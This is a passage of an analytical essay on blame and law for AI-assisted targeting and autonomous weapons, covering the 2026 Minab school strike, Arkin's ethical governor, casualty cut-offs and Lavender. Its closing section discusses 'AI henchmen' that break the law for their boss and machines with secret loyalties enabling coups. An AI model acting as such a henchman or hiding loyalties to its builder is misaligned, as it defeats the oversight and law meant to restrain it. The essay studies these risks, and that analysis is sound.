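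Suing the manufacturer is attractive because product liability often does not require proof of carelessness. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court gave military contractors a strong defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company could still be liable for a seeker that failed to meet its specification, but it would be much harder to sue over a weapon that strikes without checking for civilians if the army ordered that design.

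State responsibility covers the most cases. As Kumar explains, a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation for the victims. Nobody has to identify a guilty officer first, so a government can owe reparation even when the blame can't be traced to individuals. This duty is like the drug company's duty to compensate a patient it did not wrong, except that the state has broken the law. But governments rarely offer reparation. The United States has usually made ex gratia payments without admitting wrongdoing, and has disciplined personnel in only a few cases.

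### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested how ordinary people assign blame when a machine makes the decision. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues ran three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Each participant read that either a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide. About 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80% said the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding.

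Participants still blamed humans and machines differently, depending on which choice the agent made. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the chain of command, because people more readily see a human pilot than a machine as part of a military structure whose approval helps to justify its members' actions. If so, the public gives some weight to obeying orders even when the agent is only imagined, and more weight for a human than for a machine.

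Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's case, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. People in all three countries were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

Neither experiment can settle who deserves blame, since people may be mistaken about machines. Kneer and Christen's result is still worrying for anyone who hopes commanders will answer for autonomous weapons. If members of a court-martial reason as these participants did, an officer will fare better by saying the weapon decided for itself, although the philosophers' replies to Sparrow would not excuse the officer on that ground.

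### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and most of the dead were children. People had chosen the missiles' targets in advance, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The case is useful because people were involved at every step and it is still hard to say which of them is to blame.

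The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images that Human Rights Watch reviewed show that a wall went up between the two in 2016, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

Nobody has established an exact death toll. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157. Iran has put the figure at 168 or more, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), and several early accounts, including Kumar's, give at least 175. Iran restricted the internet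 during the war, which made independent counting difficult.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike, although Rona wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded it. News organisations reported that month that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible and blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a summary in The Week, *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. The full inquiry was nearly complete by the autumn. In October, officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon appears not to have published it since.

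In the main official finding so far, a UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times article *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not try anyone.

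Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who anonymously described the Pentagon's inquiry to reporters. According to their account, published in the Los Angeles Times, the database that American planners use still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. In a documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, a former intelligence analyst alleges that this was normal: staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years, fell far behind, and warned superiors, who considered the situation acceptable.

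Then the administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the old entry into the Maven Smart System along with many others. Maven helped them prepare lists in several minutes instead of hours, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

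Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and the command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

The UN mission differs on one point, saying that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it properly. Both accounts could be true, because an old database entry would have made a tip about a commander more believable. But a planner who trusts an old entry makes a different mistake from one who acts on a fresh tip, and only the unpublished report is likely to show how the two were connected.

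The role of AI is also less certain than many headlines suggest. In March Bo thought it unlikely to have been the main cause, and Chatham House noted that nobody had confirmed its use in the strike. The officials who later spoke of overreliance said that people had mistaken the school for a barracks years earlier, and that software then passed the error along quickly while others assumed someone had checked. These officials may have had reasons to stress the software and the staffing cuts, just as Palantir has reasons to stress the data. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into a strike with fewer chances to catch the error.

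Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, concludes that the attack appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, and treats whether it was a war crime as a separate question. If it did breach those rules, the American government would owe reparation even if no official committed a crime.

Convicting an individual would be much harder. The UN mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would have to identify a person who was aware of it. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officer who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. Recklessness that is obvious in the institution as a whole may not be present in any one member. Command responsibility would not make a conviction easier, because a subordinate who makes an honest mistake has committed no crime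 for a commander to answer for.

The best candidates for blame are probably people who knew the records were badly out of date and still let planners use them at that pace without a fresh check. If the former analyst is right, such people exist. They would be to blame in Himmelreich's sense for imposing a risk, even though none of them had heard of this school. Simpson and Müller's conditions also count against them, because the available technology easily allowed a check of recent satellite images.

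### People who approve targets at speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Woodcock and Dorsey doubt that a human decision means much at such speeds. They argue that people in these systems increasingly approve what the software presents without questioning the intelligence behind it, because they trust the output, cannot see where the data came from and have little time.

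They cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. These averages make the work seem more rushed than it is, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war. If checking recent images of a site takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in a long week, but its one remaining member would have needed about ten weeks. At 1,000 targets an hour, an army would need 500 people checking at every moment. So speed did not make checking impossible on the first day of the war, but it nearly would at the rate the Pentagon hopes for.

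An approver who checks only that a target's file is complete, and not whether the building is still a barracks, comes close to carrying out a command literally. The file would look the same if the building had since become a school. The rule about manifestly unlawful orders does not help, because a set of coordinates is not obviously criminal. Most of the people who handled the Minab target could probably say truthfully that they had no reason to refuse.

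Approvers still differ from the munition in a way that matters for blame, because they can wonder about the clinic, ask when someone last photographed the site, and refuse to sign until they get an answer. Those who sign knowing that they have not really checked are at fault for telling everyone after them that a check has taken place. If their superiors have set a pace at which no one could check, the superiors carry more of the blame, and the approvers' best defence is that they said at the time that the pace was too fast.

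Slower approval can also fail. The strike on the Kunduz hospital took place in 2015, before Maven existed, and an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 after a misidentification. People with time to think also see what they expect to see. But when they have that time, a doubtful colleague has a chance to speak, and an investigator can later ask what they thought.

Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These functions have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. In February, some Central Command staff had believed that the software already made these checks.

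## Programming a weapon to weigh consequences, from 2007

Palantir's new functions check a target before people approve it. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a check inside the weapon itself that would stop a robot from firing unlawfully. The US Army Research Office funded the work. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may shoot.

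Arkin thought that robots might eventually spare civilians better than soldiers do, because robots do not get frightened or angry and can carry better sensors. According to Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Arkin cited an Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq, some of whom tolerated abuse and torture. Arkin concluded that a robot need not be perfect, only better than such soldiers. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, disagrees with Arkin about how hard this would be, but cannot easily imagine a better moral reason for building such weapons. The public may want more than a modest improvement. In Arkin's own survey, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, though the typical respondent was a Western man in his 20s or 30s.

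### The steps of the ethical governor

Arkin called his check an "ethical governor", after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe what happens when the software proposes to fire:

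1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a medical facility.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as a standing order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
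4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.
5. If the remaining harm is acceptable given the target's importance, it lets the robot fire. Otherwise it blocks the attack.

The governor permits an attack only if the identification of the target is certain enough, and only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. When it blocks an attack because of a prohibition, it shows the operator which rule the attack would have broken. It checks attacks that the robot itself proposes. Whether a machine should refuse a direct human order is a separate question.

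Because the governor requires an obligation to attack, it is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack many targets they have no duty to attack. Its search for a less harmful attack comes closest to weighing consequences. In the prototype, a simulated aircraft carried a chain gun, missiles and 500-pound bombs. The software started with the most effective weapon, discarded every release position that would break a prohibition, and chose the remaining position with the lowest expected casualties and damage. If the harm was still too great, it tried a less effective weapon. If no weapon was acceptable, it abandoned the attack.

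A table set how much civilian harm was acceptable for a target's importance. It allowed none for targets of the lowest importance, and even harm that the software classed as "high" for targets of the highest. The researchers invented these values for the demonstration, so someone would have to choose the values for a real weapon. The governor could then apply them quickly and consistently, whether or not they were good.

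### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for simulating robots. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral. Its control software proposes to attack, as it does whenever it identifies an enemy. The governor blocks the attack because its rules forbid attacks near cultural landmarks, and the researchers counted the cemetery as one.

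In another scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects positions from which a bomb would damage either building and finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi may still die, but the software allows the strike because the convoy is important enough to permit limited civilian harm.

These scenarios show that the logic works if its inputs are correct. The simulated aircraft had already identified the enemy and knew where the hospital was. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing technology could not identify targets this accurately in most situations, although they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. The governor's prohibitions, like any list of protected sites, cannot protect a clinic that nobody has mapped.

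The group also gave the robot a variable called "guilt", without claiming that the robot would feel anything. Guilt rises when people criticise the robot or when it finds that an attack did more harm than it should have. As guilt rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at a set maximum it can do only jobs such as reconnaissance. In one simulation, a robot helicopter drops a bomb expecting no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. With a maximum of 100, the robot adds

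0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The factor of 0.75 would be lower for a more important mission, so the same harm would produce less guilt. The two deaths contribute 2 of the 77 points in the brackets, and the other 75 are for casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. If the robot's instructions had allowed that much harm, the same two deaths would have added 1.5 points instead of 57.75. Another term, which was zero here, gives infinite weight to friendly casualties, so one death on the robot's own side would disarm it at once.

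The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions. But the design itself mostly measures whether the robot exceeded its allowance, so it would do little to correct an allowance that was too high.

In his 2007 report, Arkin called the project's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design. In an interview with Weng, he said his group had developed a version for health care.

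### How the US military estimates civilian casualties

Armed forces already make estimates like the governor's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes an American procedure with up to five levels of analysis. An analyst finds the hospitals, homes and other civilian places near a target and draws a hazard area around the target, sized for the weapon and its accuracy. If no civilian place lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more exact figures but puts more restrictions on the attack. For example, a delayed fuse can make a bomb explode underground or inside the target building, so fewer fragments fly out.

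At the first three levels, the hazard area extends to the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. The fourth level covers structural damage to nearby buildings, on the assumption that most civilians will be indoors. Only the fifth includes an estimate of civilian casualties, made using population density tables.

The procedure does not account for passers-by whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. Secondary explosions matter when the target is a missile launcher, which may have missiles on board. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were there,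 according to Defense Daily.

The manual includes a warning to commanders not to mistake its estimates for "an exact science". Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners at the time used old census figures and that the Pentagon never compares predicted deaths with actual deaths. The Pentagon answered that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates its methods with data from strikes. If Garlasco is right, a computer running the same procedure would repeat its errors faster, and correcting them would require counting the people killed.

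### Casualty cut-offs

A casualty cut-off is the highest number of expected civilian casualties that a commander may accept without asking someone more senior. Adams (2017) describes it as a limit on the commander's authority, above which decisions can go to the highest levels of government. It therefore differs from the legal limit, since a strike below the cut-off may still be disproportionate and one above it may be lawful.

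Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that American cut-offs for civilian deaths grew out of a missed chance on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people with him were not civilians. Commanders wanted to set a number in advance. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was 30, and for much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* found no clear formula behind the numbers used in Syria. Officials considered strategy, the law and the likely backlash, and often relied on subjective assessments.

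Asking a senior officer can be a weak check. Gersten said he had woken General Lloyd Austin at night to request a cut-off of 15, and that Austin always told him to do what he thought best. The request at least makes two people think about the civilians. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, argued that lower cut-offs lead to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, replied that a cut-off of zero prolonged the campaign and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Pentagon dropped cut-offs in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful.

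If a weapon with a programmed cut-off for expected harm loses its radio link, it cannot get approval for a strike that exceeds the cut-off, even one that might be justified. If the expected harm is below the cut-off, the weapon strikes without anyone considering whether the target is worth that harm.

### The numbers alleged for Lavender

The best-known allegation about cut-offs concerns a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the text reposted by Green Social Thought, two of his sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative Lavender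 marked. They said the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths when assassinating low-ranking militants. For some senior commanders, the army allegedly approved killing more than 100 civilians.

The reporting also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when marked men came home, often to their families, as The Conversation explains. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes a reported error rate of 10%, and the errors included people who only shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone number. According to Fortune (2024), the army had historically allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior operative.

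The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that the army assesses each strike and does not carry it out if the expected civilian harm is excessive. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after Hamas's attack that day, but said its conduct was lawful.

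If the alleged figures are right, 100 strikes with a cut-off of 15 could kill 90 operatives, ten men whom the system had marked by mistake, and up to 1,500 bystanders. Many strikes would have killed fewer bystanders than the cut-off allowed. Proportionality requires an attacker to consider the advantage expected from each attack, and an attacker who applies one cut-off to every junior operative does not do this. People would have chosen the cut-off for the names the software supplied. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* similarly argues that a human chain of command dictates how the army uses these systems.

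### The launcher beside the clinic

Suppose each of the 12 people in the clinic has a 0.3 chance of dying if the munition strikes the launcher now. The expected number of deaths is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. If the munition waits 20 minutes, most of the patients will have gone home and the expected number falls to 0.2, but the launcher has a 0.25 chance of escaping.

A cut-off of 5 permits the strike, and a cut-off of 3 blocks it unless someone more senior approves. Neither result depends on what the launcher is about to do or on the option to wait. Arkin's governor has some advantage over a fixed cut-off because it factors in the target's importance. But its search covers weapons, firing patterns and release positions, not later times. If 3.6 deaths counts as acceptable for such a target and the search finds no less harmful way to attack, the governor lets the munition strike at once.

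The duty to take precautions favours waiting if the delay is militarily acceptable, because waiting reduces expected deaths by 94% and still leaves a 75% chance of destroying the launcher. Just Security calls precautions the more protective rule on the battlefield, since proportionality compares two unlike things that are both hard to measure. The munition should clearly wait if the launcher has no missiles left, but a 25% chance of escape may be too high if the launcher is about to fire on a brigade.

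To compare the options in one formula, let V be the number of civilian deaths that destroying the launcher would be worth, and assume that any strike destroys it. Striking now scores V − 3.6, and waiting scores 0.75V − 0.2. Striking now is better only if

V − 3.6 > 0.75V − 0.2, which means V > 13.6.

A commander who thinks the launcher is worth 10 deaths should therefore wait. Striking now would seem proportionate by itself, because 10 is well above 3.6, but it would be worse than waiting.

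The commander cannot get V from this calculation. Suppose that a launcher that escapes would kill 40 soldiers. Waiting saves 3.4 civilians, but the 0.25 chance of escape means 10 expected deaths among soldiers, so the munition should strike now if soldiers and civilians count equally. If a soldier's death counts a quarter as much as a civilian's, those 10 deaths count as 2.5 and the munition should wait. Better sensors might improve the estimate of 40, but they could not show how much a soldier's life should count.

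The average of 3.6 can also result from different risks. If the deaths are independent of each other, there is about a 12% chance that more than five people die. If the roof either falls on everyone or holds, there is a 30% chance that all 12 die. A cut-off based on the average does not distinguish between these two strikes.

### Whether moral judgement can become code

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that proportionality involves an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will harm civilians least. The hard problem is to decide whether the military gain justifies the harm, which Sharkey thinks requires an experienced human commander. Arkin's governor uses its search to address the easy problem, but its table presupposes an answer to the hard one.

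Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a legal version of this argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compares the decision to kill with a trial. A court that replaced its judges with an automatic procedure would no longer do justice, even if its verdicts were mostly accurate, because a person has to consider the case. He reads the law of war as requiring human judgement in the same way.

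Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, replies that a commander can make the judgement in advance by limiting where the weapon operates, which might mean sending it to an area of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. Müller considers it an empirical question whether such weapons will obey the law, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not. His example is convincing because there are no civilian sites such as clinics at sea. In a town, few commanders could judge every possible strike in advance, as the ICRC asks them to.

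Sharkey's objection also applies to people to some extent. If nobody can measure how many deaths a launcher is worth, a general's answer isn't necessarily accurate either. But a general can explain the answer to a lawyer, hear an objection and reconsider. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if there is time for the conversation, and planners using Maven often didn't have it.

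Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser go further in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), arguing that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. However carefully someone writes the rules, following them will sometimes be plainly wrong, and people recognise those cases through abilities such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as morally important. They hold that machines cannot have these abilities even in principle.

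The governor's cemetery rule protects soldiers at a funeral, but it would also protect a launcher that parks among the graves to shell a town. Engineers could add an exception for launchers, and then another for a launcher whose crew is surrendering, but they would have to keep correcting the list as people thought of new cases.

This makes it hard to believe that a list of rules will ever be complete, but it is much less clear that no machine could acquire the missing judgement. A language model learns from examples, as people largely do, without being given a full list of moral rules. Purves and his co-authors would say that it still lacks real moral perception, but that objection depends on a view about minds rather than on the limits of rules.

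Schieman argues, more cautiously, that following the law is harder than engineers tend to assume. Some laws are as specific as a computer instruction, but others are very general, and many depend on vague words. One article requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions", so what it demands depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Schieman had the same difficulty when he told his son not to hit people. He meant to allow self-defense but struggled to list the exceptions.

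Laws also have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally understood this as a ban on assassination, which a reader could not easily guess from the text. Medical vehicles with a red cross are protected, but rules of engagement have sometimes let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A machine could apply both rules sensibly only if it knew why each one exists.

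Schieman considers the reply that a weapon need only comply with the law, even if it doesn't understand any rules. Engineers could train it on examples of lawful attacks, and he has some sympathy for this. But he points out that the weapon might learn to avoid attacking civilians only when other things are equal, whereas the law forbids attacking them at all. The two rules would produce the same behaviour in ordinary tests and differ only when attacking civilians offered a large enough gain. He also worries that trained systems fail in situations very different from their training, though this problem has become somewhat less serious as models have improved. It is still difficult to tell from a model's good behaviour which rule it has learned.

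### Doing the right thing for no reason

In their second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine might make the right decision every time. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He follows every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still find something wrong with his killing, because he acts for a terrible reason. They argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons either, so its decisions will always be morally deficient in at least one respect.

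The comparison is not very close, because the machine has no reason for what it does, not even a bad one like the racist's. He is disturbing largely because of his hatred and the suspicion that he would break the rules if he could. A guided missile has no reasons either, and people judge its use by the reasons of whoever fired it. The argument is stronger when a weapon chooses among targets that its commander never considered, because then nobody has a reason for killing that particular person. Even so, the people in the clinic would surely rather be spared by a machine that had no reason to spare them than be killed by a soldier, even if his reason was good.

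### Why the law does more than weigh

If a weapon kills without regard to consequences, programming it to weigh them is not enough, because a machine that did nothing else could attack civilians on purpose. Suppose bombing a crowded market would kill 50 people and had a 2% chance of frightening the enemy into a surrender that would save 5,000. The expected number of lives saved is 100, so a machine that only counted lives would bomb the market.

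The legal principle of distinction forbids aiming at the market, whatever the expected gain. Proportionality doesn't change this, because it applies only to harm that is incidental to an attack on a military target. Consequences therefore matter under the law only among attacks that its fixed prohibitions allow. Arkin's governor has the same structure, since it checks the prohibitions first and then minimises harm. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as protecting rights and the search for minimal harm as utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the best total outcome.

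A penalty for civilian deaths, like the λ that made the munition attack from the south, cannot replace a prohibition, because a large enough gain will always outweigh it. A prohibition removes the attack from the list of options before the machine compares scores.

There are practical reasons to want a fixed prohibition. Armies are bad at predicting whether terror will make an enemy surrender, and they have an interest in believing that it will. In some extreme case, the prohibition may forbid an attack that would save many more people than it killed. That risk seems worth accepting, because anyone deciding on an attack could seldom know in advance that it would have this result.

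Even a fixed prohibition on attacking civilians requires engineers to set a threshold for how probable it must be that a person is a fighter before the weapon attacks. The estimated probability never reaches 100%, so a rule against any risk of attacking a civilian would stop the weapon from attacking people at all. If the threshold is 95% and the weapon's estimates are accurate, one in 20 of the people it attacks at exactly that threshold will be a civilian. The prohibition then covers only people whom the software classifies as civilians, so it does not protect civilians misclassified as fighters.

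### Whether prohibitions bind a machine

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves question whether moral prohibitions apply to robots in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017). Many people believe it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five. But such prohibitions concern what agents may do, and Talbot, Jenkins and Purves assume that robots are not agents. A rockfall that kills one person does nothing wrong, and anyone would prefer it to a rockfall that kills five. They conclude that robots should act as if only consequences mattered, even if that is a false account of how people should act.

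The people who make robots, however, are agents. Talbot and his co-authors accept that it is sometimes wrong to build a robot that acts in this way, even though the robot itself would do nothing wrong. They also argue that it can be right for uncertain designers to build a robot that follows a moral view they think is false.

For weapons, the point about makers matters most. A commander who may not order the bombing of a market also may not launch a weapon that will bomb one whenever it calculates that the overall consequences favour doing so. The prohibition binds both the commander and the engineers, and they obey it by building it into the weapon. The case for a robot that counts only consequences is stronger when everyone it might harm is also safer because of it, as with a machine that steers falling rubble towards the emptiest street. A weapon that might bomb people in a market to frighten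 their government does not make those people safer.

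## Whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order, from 2009

Arkin's governor checked attacks that the robot proposed, but a commander's direct order is a harder case. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) asked whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answered "an unequivocal yes", and saw no reason to make a robot more obedient than a soldier, who has to obey only lawful orders.

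Refusal here means that a machine declines to carry out an order it has received and could carry out. A jammed gun doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a landmine, Grimal and Pollard's example of a weapon with no way to refuse. In Arkin's design, the robot refuses by doing nothing. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) explains that the governor then notifies the robot's planning software so that it can look for another way to do the job.

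### Two keys to fire, one to stop

Arkin told Hyman that the design has a negative override, like a big red button marked "don't shoot", and a positive one for when the robot refuses to attack but the operator says it can. One operator can stop the weapon at once, without giving a reason. Forcing it to fire takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who each send a separate coded message from outside the weapon. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the attack appears to break and tick each one off. The system logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities.

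Once people override the robot's objection, Arkin and colleagues no longer count it as autonomous. They treat it as an extension of those people, who accept all responsibility for what it does. That would meet Sparrow's demand for someone to blame, at least for attacks the robot had objected to.

They allow an override because Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, held that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and must then bear the guilt. Even so, they suggest it may be wise to leave out the positive override, so that the system can err only by not firing. That seems the better choice for most weapons, because a commander facing a real catastrophe usually has others, and two keys are weak protection against a crime ordered from above. The reported order to kill two men clinging to a wreck in the Caribbean involved two senior officials, a defense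 secretary and an admiral.

The published logic also has an odd flaw. The robot may fire if the governor permits it or the operator has switched on the override, but not if both are true (engineers call this an "exclusive or"). Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator switches on the override to stop it. If the governor then detects the clinic and withdraws permission, only the second condition is true. Taken literally, the rule now allows the weapon to fire, unless the two-key check catches the error. A stop button that always blocks firing would avoid this.

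An experimenter tested the software that briefs operators before a mission by posing as an inexperienced user. One of the two missions was based on video footage in which a helicopter pilot is ordered to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the rules on prisoners. Later experiments would have to test whether real operators paid attention to them.

### Soldiers who won't fire on their own people

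Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons partly because they would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians. A ruler who orders troops to shoot protesters has to worry that they will refuse or turn on him, but he would not have that worry with obedient machines. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported a related warning from Sharkey and others that autonomous weapons would be more likely to carry out unlawful orders if programmed to.

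The campaigners concluded that states should ban the weapons, but the same argument could support building weapons that can refuse orders. Machines even have some advantages in refusing, because they don't feel much of the pressure that keeps soldiers from doing so. Grimal and Pollard mention the threat of court-martial, loyalty to the group and the fear of looking like a coward.

One soldier's refusal rarely stops an order from being carried out. Dursi and Maples refused to shoot at My Lai, and the people in the ditch died anyway. A ruler is restrained because many soldiers might refuse and he cannot tell in advance which ones. Suppose he has 1,000 soldiers and each has a 30% chance of refusing to shoot. If they decide independently, he can expect about 300 refusals. If he instead has 1,000 machines running the same software, and there is a 30% chance that the software refuses, there is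 a 70% chance that all 1,000 obey. Real soldiers influence each other, so the actual difference is smaller. The ruler can also test the order on one machine in a simulation beforehand and, if it refuses, have engineers retrain the software until it obeys.

### Henchmen and law-following machines

The most developed proposal for preventing this comes from lawyers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which could include flying military drones or issuing commands to soldiers. A loyal agent could be an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever this serves its boss and it expects to get away with it. The law-following AI they propose is just as loyal within the law but refuses to break it.

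Unlike a munition that follows its orders literally, a henchman weighs consequences carefully, but only the consequences for its boss. It would avoid a crime that investigators could easily trace. So giving a machine foresight does not by itself make it safer to command.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that officials obey the law partly because someone may prosecute or sue them, which would not deter a machine. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may decline to help. He also needs a working economy, which strikers can damage. If obedient machines replace enough of these people, he needs far less human cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar add the danger of secret loyalties, where someone builds a machine that appears to serve the state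 but really serves them. Such a machine might also refuse orders, but to serve its builder rather than the state.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without granting them any rights, and to require designers to make the agents comply. Language models can already read and reason about laws as written, so O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose translating statutes into code, as Arkin did with his list of prohibitions. Anyone who wants to deploy an agent that wields government power would first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the agent must do so even when someone instructs it not to.

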